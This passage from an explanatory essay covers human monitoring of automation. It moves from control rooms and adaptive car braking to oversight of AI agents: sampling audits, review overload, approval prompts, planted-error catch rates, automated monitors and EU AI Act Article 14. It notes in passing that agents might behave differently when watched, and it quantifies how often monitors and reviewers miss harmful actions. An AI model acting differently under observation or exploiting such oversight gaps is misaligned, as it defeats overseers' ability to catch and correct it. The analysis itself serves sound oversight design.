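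Handing the task back to the person means more misses for a while. If people without automation miss 27 per cent of faults, as Onnasch and colleagues found, they miss about 4.3 of the 16 in a ten-minute block. If an automatic system corrects 14 of the 16 and a person catches a third of the rest, about 1.3 are missed, so the manual block adds about three misses. If it then doubled the person's detection rate to two thirds, it would prevent about 0.7 misses in each later automated block, and the improvement would have to last about 45 minutes to make up for the extra misses.

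Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift for a different reason, to keep manual skills from decaying. She wrote that if this suggestion was "laughable" for a plant, its operators needed simulator practice instead. She also knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

### Letting the machine act

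When a process can cause damage faster than a person can respond, the fault window is zero and checking more often won't help. Bainbridge concluded that failures within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, showed that a fixed rule for who has the final say is unwise where safety is at stake, and that responsibility should move between person and computer depending on the situation. He used probabilities to analyse the principle, held by many designers, that a person should always have the final say. His analysis allowed for operators who distrust a warning or misread the situation, and for the speed of the process.

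Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, applied the idea to cars that follow the vehicle in front automatically. Twenty students in a driving simulator had to brake hard when that vehicle slowed suddenly. They took 1.62 seconds on average to react before an alert was introduced, and 1.29 seconds after several trials with it. When the alert then failed to sound, they took 2.63 seconds. Ten of them had a second missed alert straight afterwards and reacted much faster. But the students' trust in the alert soon recovered, so a missed alert would probably not keep a driver watchful for long.

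The researchers then simulated emergencies at 100 kilometres an hour, with drivers who became less vigilant after a run of uneventful automatic driving. The table gives the share of 5,000 simulated trips that ended in a collision, for drivers who relaxed quickly and were occasionally alerted by a close approach.

| What the car does in an emergency | Collisions when 80 metres behind | Collisions when 50 metres behind |
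|---|---|---|
| Sounds an alert and leaves braking to the driver | 26% | 30% |
| Sounds an alert, then brakes if the driver hasn't done so within two seconds | 0% | 26% |
| Sounds an alert and brakes at once | 0% | 0% |

At 80 metres there was time to let the driver respond first, but at 50 metres the two-second wait used up the time needed to brake.

The zero in the last row depends on the car always recognising an emergency correctly. A real car would sometimes brake hard for no reason with another vehicle close behind, and the simulation did not include that risk. The simulated drivers' psychological states were also assumptions. When drivers relaxed half as quickly, there were 19 collisions at 50 metres with an alert alone, compared with 1,280 in the middle row. Inagaki and colleagues acknowledged that drivers who know the car may brake for them could become less vigilant, which would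 offset some of the benefit.

A machine that acts on its own can also surprise people. While Inagaki was testing a car that helped with the steering, its computer classified him as not driving actively and returned the steering to him. He had heard a spoken message but hadn't understood it, and the car went straight at a bend and crossed the lane boundary. For emergencies, he and his colleagues preferred a machine that acts and tells the driver at the same time.

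### Working out a design

A designer can estimate the effect of these measures before building anything.

1. List every channel that the operator has to watch, and the share of time that other duties leave for watching.
2. For each channel, estimate how long a look takes and how long the fault window lasts, after subtracting the time needed to respond.
3. Divide each look time by its fault window and add up the results. This is the share of time that the channels need.
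4. Compare that with the time available, and calculate the share of faults that the operator will miss.
5. Multiply by how often each fault occurs and how much harm a miss does, then decide whether the result is acceptable.

In an invented example, a control room operator spends 60 per cent of the time on other duties, watches for the other 40 per cent, and notices a visible fault in 90 per cent of looks. A leak shows on the cameras as steam for only 20 seconds, although the operator has a minute to see the leak and still close the valve.

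| Channel | Time per look | Fault window | Share of time needed | Share needed after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six pump gauges | 1 second each | 30 seconds | 20% | 6.7% |
| Two cameras | 3 seconds each | 20 seconds | 30% | 10% |
| Reactor temperature | 1 second | 10 seconds | 10% | 10% |
| Event log | 6 seconds | 2 minutes | 5% | 5% |
| Total | | | 65% | 31.7% |

The channels need 65 per cent of the operator's time, so the operator will inevitably miss some faults. If the shortage of time is spread evenly across the channels, the operator misses 45 per cent of faults when looks are evenly spaced and 57 per cent when they are randomly timed.

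The designer replaces the six pump gauges with one display that takes two seconds to read, and adds a marker to each camera picture that stays lit for a minute after any sign of steam, so the operator has sixty seconds to notice it. Checking the channels now takes less time than the operator has. If the operator spreads the spare time across all the channels, they miss about 8 per cent of faults when the looks are evenly spaced and 32 per cent when they are random. The designer should report both figures.

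Whether that is acceptable depends on the fault. Missing a tenth of minor pump faults may be tolerable if someone finds them at the next inspection. If the reactor overheats once in ten years, the operator will miss it about once in 30 to 130 years. If a miss would destroy the reactor, that is probably too often, and an automatic shutdown should take over. The operator would then have one fewer channel to monitor and would miss between 2 and 19 per cent of the other faults. The shutdown system would need regular testing and would occasionally stop the reactor unnecessarily.

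The accuracy of all these figures depends on the underlying estimates, and test faults spread through real shifts would give better estimates than a short trial.

### Why "monitor carefully" is not enough

Telling operators to monitor carefully will probably do little to reduce the expected number of misses, because it doesn't lengthen a fault window, shorten a look or remove a channel. It could help operators who have spare time or aren't concentrating, but even for them the evidence is discouraging. Many students in Skitka's and Onnasch's experiments missed faults that their aids didn't announce, although they knew the aids could fail.

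Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment held them accountable, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. These pilots may already have been more careful, in which case an instruction would not make other pilots behave the same way.

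In the control room before the changes, monitoring the channels requires 65 per cent of the operator's time, but the operator has only 40 per cent available for it. An operator who responds to the instruction by watching the reactor more closely will have to spend less time watching the pumps, the cameras or the log.

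## Human oversight of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code or sending messages. A person who supervises AI agents is short of time in the same way as the control room operator, because they can read only one agent's log at a time.

A pilot can read an instrument in half a second, but it may take minutes to work out what an AI agent has done and whether it should have done it. A person who spends two minutes on each of ten agents gets back to the first one after twenty minutes, and an agent can delete a folder in less than a second. The time available to catch and correct a mistake depends on the action. It may be days if the mistake is easy to undo, but there is none once an agent has emailed a customer. Making the agent wait for approval gives the person time to catch mistakes, but it also delays the work.

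An agent's log has no bandwidth, so the 2W rule gives no rate for looking at it. Nobody knows in advance how often an agent's faults will occur or what they will look like. A control room's designer can list the likely faults and estimate a window for each, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can do this for agents, because developers build them to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions.

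Faults can also occur together. Twenty copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas twenty pumps of the same make usually wear out at different times. This increases the damage, although a reviewer who finds the mistake in one log then knows what to look for in the others. An agent's behaviour may also depend on whether anyone is watching, which would violate the assumption that faults start independently of the checks.

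### Reading one action in fifty

Suppose agents take 48,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each action they read. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer reads 960 actions, or 2 per cent. If they pick actions at random, any given harmful action has a 98 per cent chance of going unread.

Now suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, which makes 48 a day, and that the reviewer recognises every harmful action they read. The chance of seeing at least one that day is

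1 − 0.98⁴⁸ ≈ 62%.

Over five days, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one harmful action rises to 99 per cent. But the reviewer sees on average only about one of each day's 48 harmful actions, so the audit stops almost none of them. It works much better as a way for the company to learn that its agents sometimes do harm, and the company can then restrict the agents or fix the cause.

Finding no harmful actions in a day is weak evidence of safety. If three actions in 1,000 were harmful, or about 150 a day, the reviewer would still have roughly a 5 per cent chance of reading 960 actions without seeing a harmful one.

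To stop each harmful action, someone has to read every action before it takes effect. That would take fifty reviewers a combined 400 hours a day. Each would see about one harmful action among 960, and people tend to miss targets that rare.

The company could require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8 per cent of almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the reviewer in the example could read all 384 irreversible actions in 3.2 hours, before they happened, and spend the rest of the day auditing 576 others at random. This depends on software recognising which actions are irreversible. In the study, Anthropic's model Claude made that judgement, often without seeing the wider system in which the agent was working.

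The chance of catching harmful actions also depends on whether the reviewer samples whole sessions or single actions. If all 48 harmful actions happen in one agent's session, and the reviewer reads 2 per cent of sessions in full, the chance of seeing any of them is 2 per cent. Sampling single actions avoids this problem, but an action may look harmless out of context. Deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it, and the reviewer may have to read much of the log to find out whether they did.

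### More code than people can review

Software companies already produce more AI-written work than their staff can read closely. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year.

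The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People wrote about two thirds more reviews with comments than before, though these made up a fifth of a much larger total. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Most of the extra work for reviewers was approvals without comment, which roughly doubled for the median reviewer. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records can't show how many.

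The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This is only mildly reassuring, because people undo a change only after they notice something wrong with it. He and colleagues also warn that the measure misses problems such as code that is hard to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see a smaller surge.

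*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as the others, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to approval and merging. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically 8.1 percentage points fewer of those with a trace. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a few prolific contributors.

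### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve each command or change to a file. Anthropic found that new users turned off all approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts work to when it stops.)

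Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many faults the users missed. Many interruptions had little to do with faults. In 17 per cent, for example, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Users who approve each step can also correct the agent at the approval prompt, so they have less need to interrupt.

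Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people miss dangerous commands. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

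Ordinary users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many are clicking without reading. The approval rate is poor evidence of that, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. The test with planted commands is much better evidence, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic wanted people to use the product it was testing.

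Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan lets a person review a whole task once, at length, instead of making a hundred brief checks, and they may well pay it more attention. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure does not measure how often they catch dangers.

### How often people catch AI errors

Other experiments gave people more time and made checking a larger part of the job. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automated tests did not detect. Participants knew that code could pass the tests and still be wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. *LLM Judges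 Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients.

| Who checked | What they checked | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers (Anthropic) | Commands awaiting approval | 13.6% |
| Physicians (Biro and colleagues) | Messages to patients | About 25–33% |
| Programmers (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Code that passed its tests | 39% |
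| Experts (*EduPanel*) | Ratings of teaching videos | 44% |

The rates depend heavily on which errors the researchers planted. In the programming study, participants fixed the defect 8 per cent of the time in the hardest task and 75 per cent in the easiest. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29 per cent of ratings that were wrong by two points and 55 per cent of those wrong by four, and disputed 10 per cent of the correct ones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so real catch rates could be quite different.

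Still, a designer shouldn't assume that a person who reads a harmful action will recognise it. If the reviewer in the earlier example recognised 40 per cent of the harmful actions they read, the chance of finding one in a day would fall from 62 to 32 per cent. If they recognised only 13.6 per cent, as the paid testers did, the chance would be 12 per cent.

The programmers were poor judges of how well they had checked the code. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they left the defect in, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Their eye movements did not reliably differ between the two outcomes, so supervision methods that work for pilots monitoring gauges may not work for code reviewers.

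A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its tests, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the hidden defect. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After participants saw the results of their first three solutions halfway through, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent, although practice could explain some of the improvement.

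### When a monitor chooses what a person sees

An automated monitor can read every action and pass the suspicious ones to a person. If it flags 80 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones, it flags about 518 out of 48,000 actions. The reviewer can read those in 4.3 hours and sees 38 of the day's 48 harmful actions instead of one. Harmful actions also make up 7 per cent of what the reviewer reads, up from 0.1 per cent, which should make them easier to recognise.

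The other ten harmful actions are among the 47,482 that the monitor did not flag. If the reviewer reads only flagged actions, nobody will ever find these ten. If the reviewer also spends the remaining 3.7 hours each day reading 442 unflagged actions chosen at random, the chance of finding a harmful one is only about 9 per cent on any one day but 83 per cent over twenty working days. These checks could also reveal that the monitor had got worse after an update, which the reviewer might not notice from the flags alone.

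*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) found a similar benefit in a simulation of US food-assistance payments. The simulation compared two approaches, one that reviewed only the cases an AI system flagged and one that combined the flags with ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target using flags alone and 25 met it using the combination. When the AI flagged all of them, 21 and 27 jurisdictions did. Even then, the AI could not detect some kinds of error.

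Several monitors can cover some of each other's gaps. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. (He did not measure false alarms, so a system that complained about everything might have scored well.)

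*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* likewise found that automated judges had particular trouble with omissions in clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested solved the problem. The physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as other errors. Human checks may therefore be especially useful for finding what is missing, although the physicians were far from reliable. An agent might, for example, fail to make a backup before changing a database. A random audit of actions can't find that omission, because there is no action to read, so the reviewer would also have to audit some finished tasks.

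Automated reviewers can also miss faults when they can check only a limited amount of material. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked AI-written financial briefs and could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. A company that cuts the cost of its monitor by letting it read less may miss more errors without knowing how many more.

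The strongest argument for automated monitors is that people do badly when they have to approve every action. In Anthropic's experiment, having a person approve whatever the monitor let through would have added little. The monitor let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers rejected six of them, or 5 per cent. They rejected 15 per cent of the commands the monitor blocked, so the ones it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. The monitor and the testers together would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, against 89.0 per cent for the monitor alone.

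That comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Blocking harmless commands delays users and may tempt them to switch the check off. The tested check also missed 7 per cent of the attacks that outside testers had designed to find its weaknesses, though Anthropic cautions against applying that figure to ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

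On this evidence, a company whose AI agents take more actions than its staff can read should use a monitor but reserve some of its reviewers' time for actions the monitor passes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has rules on human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, a class that depends largely on what a system is for. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall into it, while an ordinary coding agent might not. The current text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseers to:

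- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

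Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, and that it divides responsibility unevenly between providers and the organisations that deploy their systems. Awareness alone may achieve little, since it did little for the programmers who knew the tests could miss defects.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, set new dates:

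| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but it does not set a minimum detection rate, limit how many systems one person may watch, or require anyone to estimate how many faults overseers will miss. A provider would have good reason to plant test errors to find out whether people can oversee its system effectively, but the article does not require it to.
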